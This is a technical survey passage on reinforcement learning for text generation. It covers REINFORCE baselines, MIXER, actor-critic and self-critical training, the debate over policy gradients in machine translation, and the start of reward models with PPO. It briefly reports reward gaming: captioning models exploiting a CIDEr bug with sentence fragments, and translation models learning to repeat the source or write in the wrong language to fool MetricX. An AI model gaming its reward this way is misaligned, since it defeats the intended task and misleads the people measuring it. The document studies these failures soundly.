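$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_t} \approx \left(R(x,y) - B\right)\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) - \mathbf{1}(y_t)\right)$$

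The second bracket is the cross-entropy gradient, with the sampled word in place of the reference word. So REINFORCE amounts to maximum likelihood training on the model's own output, weighted according to its score. The update makes the output's words more probable if it scored above the baseline and less probable if it scored below.

Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the gradient on average, provided that it doesn't depend on the sampled output:

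$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[B\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right] = B \sum_y \nabla \pi(y \mid x) = B\, \nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = B\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

The probabilities sum to one, so raising some lowers others by the same total. The argument also works at each position, where the baseline may depend on the prefix but not on the next word.

### How noisy the estimate is

In the two-token example, the model picks b with probability 0.1 at each step, and only "bb" earns a reward. Raising the first-step logit of b increases the probability of an initial b at a rate of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and an initial b is followed by a second b with probability 0.1. The true gradient for that logit is therefore 0.09 × 0.1 = 0.009.

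Without a baseline, the estimate from a single sample is 0.9 if the output is "bb", which has probability 0.01, and zero otherwise. Its mean equals the true gradient, 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, but its standard deviation is about 0.09, ten times as large. Averaging 100 samples reduces the standard error to about 0.009, still as large as the gradient.

Zaremba and Sutskever ran into this noise when checking their code. They estimated that even on a tiny problem, they would need billions of samples to tell a correct gradient from a wrong one. Instead, they had the program run every possible action sequence once and weight each by its probability, which exposed errors in their early implementations.

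How much a baseline helps depends on the rewards. The table gives the standard deviation of the single-sample estimate in the two-token example, first with the original rewards and then with 10 added to every reward. The true gradient is 0.009 in both cases.

| Baseline | Rewards of 0 and 1 | Rewards of 10 and 11 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.090 | 3.03 |
| Mean reward | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| Best constant | 0.085 | 0.085 |

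With rewards of 10 and 11 and no baseline, every sample strongly reinforces what the model wrote, which obscures the useful difference of 1. This matters for learned preference models because their zero point is arbitrary. But a constant baseline doesn't help much when the reward is rare, and it can mislead on individual samples. With any positive baseline, the output "ba" lowers the probability of an initial b, even though b is the better first token. This happens for nine in ten outputs that start with b.

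Williams proved that the baseline adds no bias but found no theoretical grounds for choosing one. The mean reward is the usual choice, though it isn't generally the best. For two actions, Weaver and Tao (2001), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, cite and re-derive a formula by Dayan that weights each action's expected reward by the probability of the *other* action. In the example this gives 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.09, nine times the mean reward. For more than two actions, *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) gives the best constant baseline as an average of the rewards, weighted toward outputs with larger squared gradients. Huang, Sheng and Zheng (2025), in *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, extend the result to rewards with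 a KL penalty.

The reward is much rarer with real text. Ten random words from a vocabulary of 10,000 have less than a one-in-a-million chance of sharing even one two-word sequence with a ten-word reference. When a sampled word leads to a low reward, the update spreads the probability it loses over the other 9,999 words in proportion to what they already had, without singling out the right one.

### The MIXER schedule

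Ranzato and colleagues never got REINFORCE to converge in a reasonable time from a randomly initialised model. Their solution, MIXER (Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce), moves gradually from one loss to the other:

1. Train with cross-entropy alone for 20 epochs, or passes through the data (25 for translation).
2. For the next five epochs, keep teacher forcing and cross-entropy for all but the last two words of each text (three for translation). The model samples those last words itself, and REINFORCE trains them on the score.
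3. Move the boundary back by another two or three words and train for five more epochs.
4. Repeat until REINFORCE covers the whole sentence, which takes seven or eight stages at the maximum lengths of 15 and 25 words.

For example, if the reference headline is "greece risks bankruptcy without radical action", the model receives the first four words in the first mixed stage and samples the last two. If it writes "radical reform", the full headline has a ROUGE-2 of 4/5, and if it writes "drastic action", 3/5. Every ending scores at least 3/5 because the given words already contain three of the five two-word sequences, so the model has to learn from the differences between endings.

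Pre-training matters because it narrows the search. Perplexity measures roughly how many words a model is choosing among at each step. Ranzato and colleagues put it at about 50 for a good model on one of their datasets and near 10,000 for a random one. Over two words, the good model therefore has about 2,500 plausible endings to choose from, compared with about 100 million for the random one.

MIXER's baseline is a linear regression that predicts the final score from the network's hidden state at each position. The regression's training error isn't backpropagated into the network, since that could create a feedback loop. MIXER has no KL penalty, so once the cross-entropy part is gone, nothing in the objective keeps the model near its starting point.

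Later experiments suggest that MIXER's results depended mostly on pre-training and little on the gradual schedule. Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, applied REINFORCE to MIXER's translation data with the same kind of linear baseline. They started from a pre-trained model, skipped the schedule, and reached a BLEU of 20.92, against 20.73 for MIXER, though their pre-trained model was also better. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, turned off the schedule and got equal or better captions in less time.

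Researchers have since returned to reference prefixes for problems that a pre-trained model can't solve. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes training in which the model sees part of a worked solution and completes the rest, with the revealed share adapted to each example. In *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL*, Wang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed how long the prefix should be. They keep the model's continuation if it is correct and otherwise train on the reference, then ask how close the resulting training texts are to the correct solutions the model would write unaided. Up to a small bounded term, the best prefix maximises the probability of reaching a correct solution that differs from the reference, multiplied by the surprisal (negative log-probability) of the rest of the reference.

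A long prefix might give a 90% chance of success but leave a surprisal of only 5, for a product of 4.5. A shorter prefix with a 30% chance and a surprisal of 40 has a product of 12, so it is the better choice even though it fails more often. MIXER's fixed schedule moves through the prefix lengths in the same order for every sentence, regardless of the model's progress.

### Results on three tasks

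Ranzato and colleagues tested MIXER with small recurrent networks. One generated headlines from the first sentences of about 180,000 news articles, another translated German subtitles of TED talks into English after training on about 153,000 sentence pairs, and a third captioned photographs from MSCOCO, which has five human captions per image. They compared MIXER with cross-entropy training, scheduled sampling, and their own end-to-end method. This last method feeds the network a weighted blend of its most probable words at each step, so backpropagation can pass through the model's own predictions, but its loss is still cross-entropy against the reference. All the scores below come from greedy decoding, which picks the most probable word at each step.

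| Task and metric | Cross-entropy | Scheduled sampling | End-to-end | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines (ROUGE-2) | 13.01 | 12.18 | 12.78 | 16.22 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 17.74 | 20.12 | 17.77 | 20.73 |
| Captions (BLEU) | 27.8 | 28.16 | 26.42 | 29.16 |

MIXER had the best score on every task. The scheduled sampling scores help explain why, because that method exposes the model to its own words but uses no sequence-level reward. In translation, scheduled sampling achieved about four-fifths of MIXER's improvement over cross-entropy (2.38 of 2.99 points). In captioning it achieved about a quarter, and on headlines it made the score worse. The simplest interpretation is that exposure bias was the main problem in translation, while the choice of objective mattered more in the other two tasks. The translations were also longer than the headlines, averaging 17.5 words against about 10,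 so errors had more words over which to build up.

That split is uncertain, though. The misaligned targets of scheduled sampling could hide a benefit from training on the model's own words, and the noise it adds could help for reasons unrelated to exposure bias. The end-to-end method also uses the model's own predictions, and it gained almost nothing in translation. The cross-entropy model was also weak. Bahdanau and colleagues trained a similar one with the same objective to a BLEU of 19.33, which is 1.6 points higher.

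The headline task gives clearer evidence that the objective matters. Each metric improved most when it was the one in training:

| Training on headlines | BLEU | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 8.16 | 13.01 |
| MIXER on BLEU | 9.32 | 15.1 |
| MIXER on ROUGE-2 | 5.80 | 16.22 |

Training on ROUGE-2 lowered BLEU well below its starting value. A likely reason is that ROUGE-2, unlike BLEU, doesn't penalize extra words. A gain on the trained metric is weak evidence of better headlines, since another metric meant to measure the same quality can fall at the same time.

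BLEU can still be a useful reward under better conditions. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used it to train modern language models to follow instructions. With five reference answers from strong models, BLEU matched people's choices between two responses 74.2% of the time, compared with 65.1% for always choosing the longer response. Training on BLEU raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on four benchmarks from 34.3 to 44.6. Training with a learned reward model raised it to 45.9, and supervised fine-tuning raised it to 40.0.

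Ranzato and colleagues also tried beam search, which improved every method. On two of the three tasks, MIXER with greedy decoding still beat every baseline with beam search, and greedy decoding was at least ten times faster than a beam of ten candidates. But beam search narrowed MIXER's lead. In translation, the lead fell from 3 points to roughly 1.6, as cross-entropy rose to about 20.3 and MIXER to about 21.9. MIXER had apparently learned, in part, to put the better translation first, where greedy decoding would find it.

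### A critic that has seen the answer

Bahdanau and colleagues attacked the noise by replacing the sampled reward with an estimate for every possible next word. They rewrote the gradient as

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_t \sum_a Q^\pi(y_{<t}, a)\, \nabla \pi(a \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

where the inner sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In the two-token example, the Q-values at the first step are 0.1 for b and 0 for a. The contribution to the first-step logit of b is then 0.09 × 0.1 = 0.009 on every sample, with no noise at all.

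The true Q-values for text are unknown, so a second network, the critic, learns to estimate them while the language model, the actor, learns to write. The critic receives the reference translation as an input, which makes the estimation much easier. This is legitimate because the critic is needed only during training. However, errors in the critic's estimates bias the gradient.

The critic learns from the Bellman equation, which links the value of one step to its reward and the value of the next. Without intermediate rewards, the Q-value of a word should equal the average Q-value of the words that could follow it, weighted by the policy's probabilities. The training target therefore includes the critic's own estimates, a practice called bootstrapping. When Bahdanau and colleagues trained the critic on the final scores instead, validation BLEU fell from 23.16 to 16.36.

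Bootstrapping needed two safeguards. The first was to compute the targets with a slowly updated copy of the critic. Without this delay, BLEU fell to 8.14. The second was a penalty that pulled all the values at each step towards their mean, because the critic tended to give much too high values to rare words that the actor almost never sampled. Without the penalty, BLEU was 20.55.

On the translation data that Ranzato and colleagues had used, the results were:

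| Training | Greedy BLEU | Beam search BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 19.33 | 21.46 |
| REINFORCE, linear baseline | 20.92 | 21.35 |
| REINFORCE, critic as baseline | 22.24 | 22.58 |
| Actor-critic | 21.66 | 22.45 |

With beam search, REINFORCE using the simple baseline did no better than cross-entropy training. The critic helped more as a baseline for REINFORCE than in the actor-critic method it was built for. Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that noise was regularising the model on a small dataset, since training on the model's own outputs slowed progress on the training set but improved validation scores.

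They countered this with two results from larger datasets. On a spelling-correction task with practically unlimited data, where overfitting was impossible, actor-critic training cut the character error rate from 40.87% to 37.0% in the hardest setting. On 12 million English–French sentence pairs, a combination of actor-critic and likelihood training raised greedy BLEU from 29.33 to 30.85, compared with 29.83 for REINFORCE with the critic. With beam search, the improvement over cross-entropy was only 0.4 points.

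### The model's own best guess as a baseline

Rennie and colleagues found a good baseline without training a second network. For each image, their self-critical method generates one caption by sampling and another by greedy decoding, and uses the greedy caption's score as the baseline. Training makes a sampled caption more probable only if it scores higher than the greedy caption, which is the one the model would produce in use. The greedy caption doesn't depend on the sampled one, so the gradient estimate stays unbiased.

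The reward in the self-critical training experiments was CIDEr, a captioning metric that compares a caption with several human ones and gives more weight to distinctive phrases. With the simplest model, cross-entropy training scored 90.9, MIXER without a baseline 101.9, full MIXER 104.9 and self-critical training 106.3. Most of the improvement came from training on the metric, and better baselines added the last few points. With a stronger model and four random seeds, the averages were 110.4 without a baseline, 113.2 with a learned one and 113.8 with the greedy one. A combination of four self-critical models scored 114.7 on the official test server, where the previous best was 104.9.

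Rennie and colleagues had already used scheduled sampling in the cross-entropy stage, feeding the model its own words up to a quarter of the time. The 15-point gain came on top of that, which suggests that the sequence-level reward was the main cause of MIXER's gains, at least in captioning.

Training also exposed a flaw in the reward. At first, the CIDEr calculation left out the end-of-sentence token, and fragments such as "with a" and "and a" accounted for most of the gains, despite features of the metric designed to prevent gaming. Counting the token as a word solved the problem, because an unfinished caption's ending then lowered its score.

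ReMax, which Huang and colleagues list among current algorithms for training language models, still uses the greedy baseline. *Back to Basics* (2024) returned to an even simpler form of REINFORCE, which treats the whole response as a single action and uses the average of all past rewards as the baseline. Other current methods sample several responses to each prompt and compare their rewards, which requires more generation but neither a critic nor a greedy output.

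## The dispute over reinforcement learning in machine translation

The early translation experiments used BLEU both to train models and to evaluate their output. Google's researchers, who were preparing a new system for Google Translate, also had people judge the output. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu et al., 2016) describes a test on 36 million English–French sentence pairs, while MIXER's translation data had 153,000 pairs.

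### Higher BLEU, same human ratings

BLEU is awkward as a reward for single sentences because it is zero whenever no four-word run matches the reference. Wu and colleagues therefore used a variant called GLEU, which counts the matching runs of one to four words and divides by the total number of such runs in the output or the reference, whichever is larger. For the headline "greece risks bankruptcy without reform" from the earlier BLEU example, ten runs match, and there are 14 runs in the output and 18 in the reference, so GLEU is 10/18, or about 0.56.

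They trained the model with maximum likelihood until it converged, then switched to policy gradients on GLEU. They used the mean score of 15 sampled translations as the baseline and added a small maximum likelihood term for stability.

| | Before policy gradients | After |
|---|---|---|
| English–German, single model (BLEU) | 24.67 | 24.60 |
| English–French, single model (BLEU) | 38.95 | 39.92 |
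| English–French, eight models combined (BLEU) | 40.35 | 41.16 |
| English–French, eight models combined (human rating, 0–6) | 4.46 | 4.44 |

The raters could tell good translations from worse ones, giving human translations an average of 4.82 and the best older phrase-based system 3.87, but they saw no improvement from reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues offered three possible reasons: 500 sentences was a small sample, a gain of 0.8 BLEU may be too small to notice, and BLEU may not measure what readers care about. They left reinforcement learning out of their experiments on Google's production data.

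Adjusting beam search, which takes less work than reinforcement learning, also produced some of the BLEU gain. With plain beam search, reinforcement learning raised BLEU on the English–French development set from 30.3 to 32.0. With beam search adjusted to discourage short and incomplete translations, it raised BLEU only from 31.4 to 32.2.

### The peakiness effect

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) suspected that even the BLEU gains had little to do with the reward.

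Their argument starts from the fact that a pretrained translation model's predictions are already "peaked", with most of the probability on a few tokens. Suppose that at some position the model chooses among three words. Word a is acceptable, b is wrong and c is the best translation:

| Word | Probability | Reward | Gradient for its logit | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 90% | 1 | +0.072 | 91.2% |
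| b | 9% | 0 | −0.083 | 7.8% |
| c | 1% | 2 | +0.011 | 0.95% |

The expected reward is 0.92, and the gradient for each logit is the word's probability times the difference between its reward and 0.92. Word a's reward is only 0.08 above the expected reward, but a is so probable that its logit rises almost seven times as fast as c's. After one step with a learning rate of 1, c, the best word, is less probable than before. Its probability starts to rise only when b's is close to zero.

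These figures use the exact gradient, so no baseline would change them. Sampling adds another problem, because c would usually be missed. According to Choshen and colleagues, translation systems typically draw between 1 and 20 samples at a time, and even 20 samples would contain no c about 82% of the time.

A model can also become more peaked when the reward carries no information. Suppose that two words have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, every output gets a reward of 1, and there is no baseline. Nine times out of ten, the model samples the common word, and that word's logit rises by 0.1 times the learning rate. One time in ten, it samples the rare word, and the common word's logit falls by 0.9 times the learning rate. The average change is zero. But each context comes up only a few times in training, and if it comes up five times, there is a 59% chance that the model samples the common word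 every time, so that the word's logit only rises.

Choshen and colleagues describe a "peakiness effect" in which training, at least at first, moves probability to the tokens that were already most probable, even if others have higher rewards.

### Simulation and a constant reward

Choshen and colleagues simulated the last layer of a translation model to see how long a better token would take to overtake the others. The simulation used a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens and starting probabilities from a real transformer. The reward was 2 for the best token, 1 for each of the ten initially most probable tokens, and 0 for all others.

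REINFORCE made the best token the most probable one within 100,000 steps only if it started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly moved in a million steps, roughly the estimated length of a real training run. This happened even though the experiment used noise-free rewards and a learning rate about a thousand times the normal one, which made the task easier than usual. Meanwhile, the distribution's average entropy, which measures how spread out it is, fell from about 3 to about 0.001.

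The simulation is pessimistic in one way, because it treats each context separately, whereas a real network shares its parameters, so a correction in one sentence can help in others. Choshen and colleagues therefore also trained a full German–English transformer with REINFORCE, using BLEU as the reward. BLEU on the test set rose from 30.31 to 30.73, and average entropy fell from 3.45 to 2.82. After training, more reference tokens ranked first and fewer ranked second, but the next few ranks showed little consistent change. This lack of change lower down limits the possible gains, because when the pretrained model's first choice was wrong, it ranked the reference token fourth or lower about half the time.

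They then repeated the experiment with a constant reward of 1 for every translation. BLEU rose to 30.72, only 0.01 less than with the real reward. When they subtracted a baseline that made the average reward zero, the model stopped learning, although such a baseline normally speeds up REINFORCE.

This is strong evidence that the reward did little in their setup, but weaker evidence that peakiness caused the gain. Sharpening every distribution without changing the ranking of the tokens would not change the output of greedy decoding. It could change the output of beam search, which compares the probabilities of whole sequences. Choshen and colleagues say only that peakiness may explain part of the improvement.

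They also criticised minimum risk training, which rescales the probabilities of the sampled translations so that they sum to one. They proved that it doesn't maximise the expected reward. In their counterexample, the best value of the model's single parameter is 0.25, but training converges to about 0.295. The expected reward there is only slightly lower, at about 0.560 instead of 0.5625.

### Kiegeland and Kreutzer's reply

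Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, suspected that reinforcement learning had little room to improve the models in the experiments, because a model that has already converged on one type of text can't gain much from more training on the same type. So they ran two versions of the German–English task. In one, they pretrained a model on IWSLT14, a set of translated talks, and continued training on the same data with policy gradients. In the other, they pretrained on WMT15, which is mostly other kinds of text, and used policy gradients to adapt the model to the talks. Both versions used BLEU as the reward.

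They varied the sampling temperature and the scale of the reward, both of which the original experiments had mostly held fixed. The temperature is a number that divides the logits before the softmax. If two words have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 1.2 lowers the 0.9 to about 0.86, and a temperature of 0.8 raises it to about 0.94. They changed the reward scale either by subtracting a running average as a baseline or by rescaling each batch of rewards to run from −0.5 to 0.5. Raw BLEU is never negative, but either change gives the worse translations a negative reward.

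The table gives BLEU scores with a beam size of five, averaged over three runs. It also gives the relative increase in the average probability of the most probable token, which is a measure of peakiness.

| Training | Same domain: peakiness | Same domain: BLEU | New domain: peakiness | New domain: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | – | 34.12 | – | 20.35 |
| Policy gradient | +25% | 34.24 | +89% | 22.62 |
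| with rescaled rewards | +24% | 34.30 | +88% | 23.50 |
| with average baseline | +28% | 34.40 | +95% | 24.53 |
| with temperature 1.2 | +17% | 34.15 | +79% | 21.58 |
| with temperature 0.8 | +30% | 34.26 | +95% | 23.82 |
| with constant reward | +1% | 34.13 | +115% | 20.35 |
| Minimum risk training | +33% | 34.68 | +104% | 27.08 |
| Maximum likelihood on references | – | – | +25% | 29.38 |

In the new domain, the constant reward made the model more peaked than any other method but didn't improve BLEU. It also lowered the average probability of the reference token by 0.12, whereas ordinary policy gradients raised it by about 0.10. Maximum likelihood training on the reference translations gave the highest BLEU and the smallest rise in peakiness. Training the model on its own translations, with no reward, also made it much more peaked without improving BLEU. So peakiness alone doesn't improve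 translations, and the reward matters.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer go further and say that BLEU gains are not tied to peakiness, but their figures don't support this very well. Across the six rows in the table that use an informative reward, the correlation between peakiness and BLEU in the new domain is about 0.95. The main exception is rescaled rewards, which have a higher BLEU than plain policy gradients and slightly less peakiness. Most likely, successful training on a reward also makes a model more confident, so peakiness and BLEU rise together without peakiness causing the gains.

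The constant-reward result of Choshen and colleagues remains partly unexplained. In the same-domain test, which is closer to theirs, the constant reward hardly changed peakiness, so that test couldn't show whether more peakiness would have raised BLEU. In the new domain, the constant reward made translations worse at the normal learning rate and improved them by an average of only 0.09 BLEU at a rate ten times lower. Kiegeland and Kreutzer suggest that same-domain gains, which were less than 0.6 BLEU even for their best method, are so small that a constant reward can look as good as a real one.

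They also tested whether low-ranked tokens can rise. In the same-domain experiments, raising the temperature or adding a baseline moved more reference tokens out of the lowest ranks. This didn't necessarily improve translations, though. A temperature of 1.2 gave slightly lower BLEU than the default of 1, and did clearly worse in the new domain.

Several of the original claims still hold. Policy gradients sharpened the model in every version, and they added little in a domain the model already knew. The proof about minimum risk training is also still valid, although that method beat all the other reward-based ones, perhaps because it learned from five translations per sentence instead of one. The claim that a meaningless reward works just as well does not hold in general, and it was too strong to say that training practically cannot move low-ranked tokens to the top.

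### A smaller vocabulary

Some of the original critics then tried to help low-ranked tokens. In *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation*, Yehudai, Choshen and colleagues (2022) blamed vocabulary size, because policy-gradient training gives direct feedback only on sampled tokens. They trained models to translate German, Czech, Russian and Turkish into English. With target vocabularies of 17,000 to 31,000 tokens, reinforcement learning added 0.3 BLEU on average. With 1,000 tokens, it added 1.2 and raised reference tokens from a much wider range of low ranks.

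But the small-vocabulary models started from lower scores and were still worse after reinforcement learning. The small-vocabulary German–English model reached 23.23, compared with 25.67 for the large-vocabulary one.

A second approach kept the large vocabulary but took the output layer's word vectors from BERT, a language model trained on much more text, and froze them. Related words have similar vectors in BERT, so updating the model for one word also affects related words. This version scored 1.5 BLEU higher on average than ordinary reinforcement learning, and two professional translators preferred its output. About 1.1 of the 1.5 points were present before reinforcement learning began, because BERT's vectors also helped maximum likelihood training. Reinforcement learning added about 0.65 BLEU with the frozen vectors and 0.2 without them. The translators compared only the two finished systems,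 so their ratings can't separate the vectors' effect on maximum likelihood training from their effect on reinforcement learning.

### Learned metrics as rewards

Since then, researchers have largely moved from word overlap to learned quality metrics, which are neural networks trained to predict human ratings of translations. *R1-T1* (2025) uses COMET, which compares the output with a reference translation. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) tries BLEU, COMET-Kiwi, and the sum of the two. COMET-Kiwi is a related metric that doesn't use a reference. Reference-free metrics need only the source sentence and the output, so training can use languages with few existing translations.

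Learned metrics address one of Google's three explanations, that BLEU misses what readers care about, but they have flaws of their own. *DeepTrans* (2025) notes that COMET works poorly on literature. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) found a more basic fault in MetricX, a leading metric with a scale from −25 to 0. When the task was to translate an English sentence into Chinese, a Korean translation scored −2.36 and an English paraphrase scored −3.08, both near the top of the scale. In some language pairs, models trained on such metrics learned to repeat the source sentence. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (Attia and Fikri, 2026) reports signs of similar over-optimisation on Central Aymara with another learned metric, BLEURT.

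These failures are also evidence in the older dispute. If training only made the model's already likely outputs more likely, regardless of the reward, it would be hard to explain why models learn to exploit a particular metric's flaws.

Liu and colleagues fixed the reward by adding a score for how well the words of the source and the translation match up, and by giving the minimum score to any output in the wrong language. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model and tested it on 1,414 language pairs. BLEU computed on word pieces rose from 17.27 to 19.49. They also had another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, score the translations against references, and the average score rose from 57.25 to 67.03.

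They included a comparison relevant to another claim by Choshen and colleagues, that reranking could achieve much of what reinforcement learning does. They generated 32 translations of each sentence with the original model, selected the one with the highest repaired reward, and used it as the reference for maximum likelihood training. The resulting model scored 18.82 BLEU, which represents about 70% of the gain from reinforcement learning. On xCOMET, a learned metric, it achieved only 36% of the gain. Much of the benefit therefore came from translations the original model could already produce in 32 attempts, but repeated training on fresh samples increased it further.

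Scores from learned metrics should be read with some caution when a related metric supplied the reward. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) similarly warn that automatic rankings may favour systems that use quality metrics to choose among candidate translations. The official WMT25 ranking relies on human evaluation instead.

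The closest recent counterpart to Google's human test comes from Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*. They trained NLLB-200, a multilingual translation model, on about 1,000 English sentences with no translations. For each sentence, the model generated several translations, and two learned metrics scored them. The training method, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. Scores on chrF++, which counts matching runs of characters and words, rose in all 13 target languages. Annotators then compared 50 pairs of translations in each of four languages without knowing which model had produced which:

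| Target language | Gain in chrF++ | Annotators' preference |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese | +3.94 | 68% for the trained model, 8% for the original |
| Bengali | +1.98 | No significant difference |
| Turkish | +0.91 | No significant difference |
| Polish | +0.41 | No significant difference |

This fits another of Google's explanations, that people don't notice small gains. The one clear success is also a special case. The original model often mixed up Traditional and Simplified Chinese characters, and some of the improvement may come from fixing that.

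Garcia-Estrada and colleagues say that gains tend to be largest where the original model is weakest. But they set Traditional Chinese aside, and in their figures for the other 12 languages, stronger starting models tended to gain more, with a rank correlation of +0.67 between starting score and gain. Choshen and colleagues would have expected this pattern. However, chrF++ scores are hard to compare across languages with different scripts.

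Dividing rewards by their standard deviation can also exaggerate trivial differences. If the model produces two translations with rewards of 0.800 and 0.801, the update is almost as strong as if the rewards had been 0.2 and 0.8. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues blame this for a collapse in Tibetan, where chrF++ fell from over 20 at the start to below 2 after a longer training run.

Google has meanwhile returned to reinforcement learning. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes open translation models trained first on reference translations and then with policy gradients on several rewards, including MetricX and a model that marks individual errors. Professional translators counted and weighted the errors in ten language pairs. The largest TranslateGemma scored clearly better than the general-purpose model it started from in seven pairs, about the same in the two pairs into German,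 and worse from Japanese into English, where it mistranslated more names. But the human evaluation didn't include the model from before reinforcement learning, so the improvement could have come mostly from training on the reference translations.

It seems settled that the reward matters, at least when the model still has something to learn from it. How far training can move a model beyond outputs it already gives high probability is still an open question, and it has come up again for models trained on checkable answers. There is also no broad human comparison yet of one strong translation model before and after reinforcement learning. Google ran this test in 2016 on 500 sentences.

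## Summaries trained on human preferences

Google's raters saw no improvement in translations from a model rewarded for word overlap. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) instead based the reward on people's judgments. Each training run generated two million texts that needed scores, but the researchers collected at most 60,000 human judgments per task, so they trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the judgments.

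### From comparisons to a reward model

People find it hard to give texts consistent absolute scores, so Ziegler and colleagues showed labellers four outputs for the same prompt and asked for the best one. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used pairs. In both projects, the reward model was a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. If people preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$, the loss for that pair is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability of their choice:

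$$L = -\log \sigma\left(R(x,y^+) - R(x,y^-)\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the model scores the preferred summary 1.2 and the other one 0.4. The gap of 0.8 corresponds to a probability of 0.69 and a loss of 0.37. The gradient pushes the two scores further apart with strength 1 − 0.69 = 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be 1.17 and the strength 0.69, so the pairs the model ranks wrongly have the most influence.

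When labellers disagree about two summaries, their choices push the gap between the summaries' scores in opposite directions, and the gap settles where the pushes balance. It therefore reflects how consistently people prefer one summary rather than how much better that summary is, so a small improvement that everyone notices produces a larger gap than a big improvement that people disagree about.

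Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. The larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time on news summaries, which it had never trained on. This was almost as often as labellers agreed with one another (66.9%). The model was also biased towards longer summaries. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, the model preferred the improved version 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. ROUGE did much worse, agreeing with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from supervised models and about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the model trained on human feedback.

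### How PPO uses the reward

Both projects then trained the language model with PPO, a policy gradient method from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO adds a learned value function and a limit on the size of updates to the basic policy gradient. The OpenAI researchers also put a KL penalty into the reward:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R - \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a summary that is 1,000 times as probable as it was under the reference policy loses 0.1 × log 1,000 ≈ 0.69 points. That cancels the advantage of a summary that people would prefer two times out of three. The penalty is meant to prevent collapse and keep outputs close to the reward model's training data. In the writing-style experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, it also had to keep the text coherent and on topic, because labellers judged only the style.

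The value function reduces noise. It is a network that estimates the value $V(s_t)$ of the prefix $s_t$ before token $t$. Write $r_t$ for the reward at that token, which is the token's share of the KL penalty plus, at the last token, the reward model's score. PPO estimates the token's advantage as

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda \delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2 \delta_{t+2} + \dots, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

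with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. In the two-token example, the empty prefix has a value of 0.01 and the prefix "b" has a value of 0.1. Suppose the model writes "ba", which earns nothing, and ignore the KL penalty. Then $\delta_1 = 0.1 - 0.01 = 0.09$ and $\delta_2 = 0 - 0.1 = -0.1$. With $\lambda = 1$, the first b gets an advantage of −0.01, and training wrongly discourages it, as REINFORCE with a positive baseline does. With $\lambda = 0$, it gets the correct advantage of 0.09.

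Lowering $\lambda$ reduces noise but adds bias when the values are inaccurate. For example, if the network wrongly gave "b" a value of 0, $\lambda = 0$ would discourage every initial b, even in "bb".

Clipping guards against updates that are too large. PPO often makes several passes through each batch of outputs (Ziegler and colleagues made four), and after the first pass the policy is no longer the one that wrote them. PPO therefore computes an importance ratio $\rho_t$ for each token and maximises the average of

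$$\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\right)$$

where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. Take $\epsilon = 0.2$. For a token with an advantage of +1, this expression stops growing once the ratio reaches 1.2, so there is no gradient to raise the token's probability further. For an advantage of −1, the gradient disappears once the ratio falls to 0.8. Taking the minimum preserves the gradient when an update has gone the wrong way. A token with an advantage of −1 and a ratio of 1.3 contributes −1.3 instead of the clipped −1.2, and training can still reduce its probability.

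Clipping measures change only from the policy that generated the current batch. Over many batches, the policy could still move far from the reference policy, so clipping doesn't replace the KL penalty.

Ziegler and colleagues checked how close PPO came to the best possible policy. They used a test task in which a sentiment classifier replaced the human labellers, which let them estimate the highest reward attainable at a given KL divergence. PPO's reward was still well below that maximum after a normal run of two million samples, but longer training closed most of the gap.

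### Comparisons with supervised training

With only 5,000 judgments, Ziegler and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 to write happier or more descriptive continuations of stories. Labellers preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% and 86% of the time. The summaries, for which they used 60,000 judgments, gave a stranger result:

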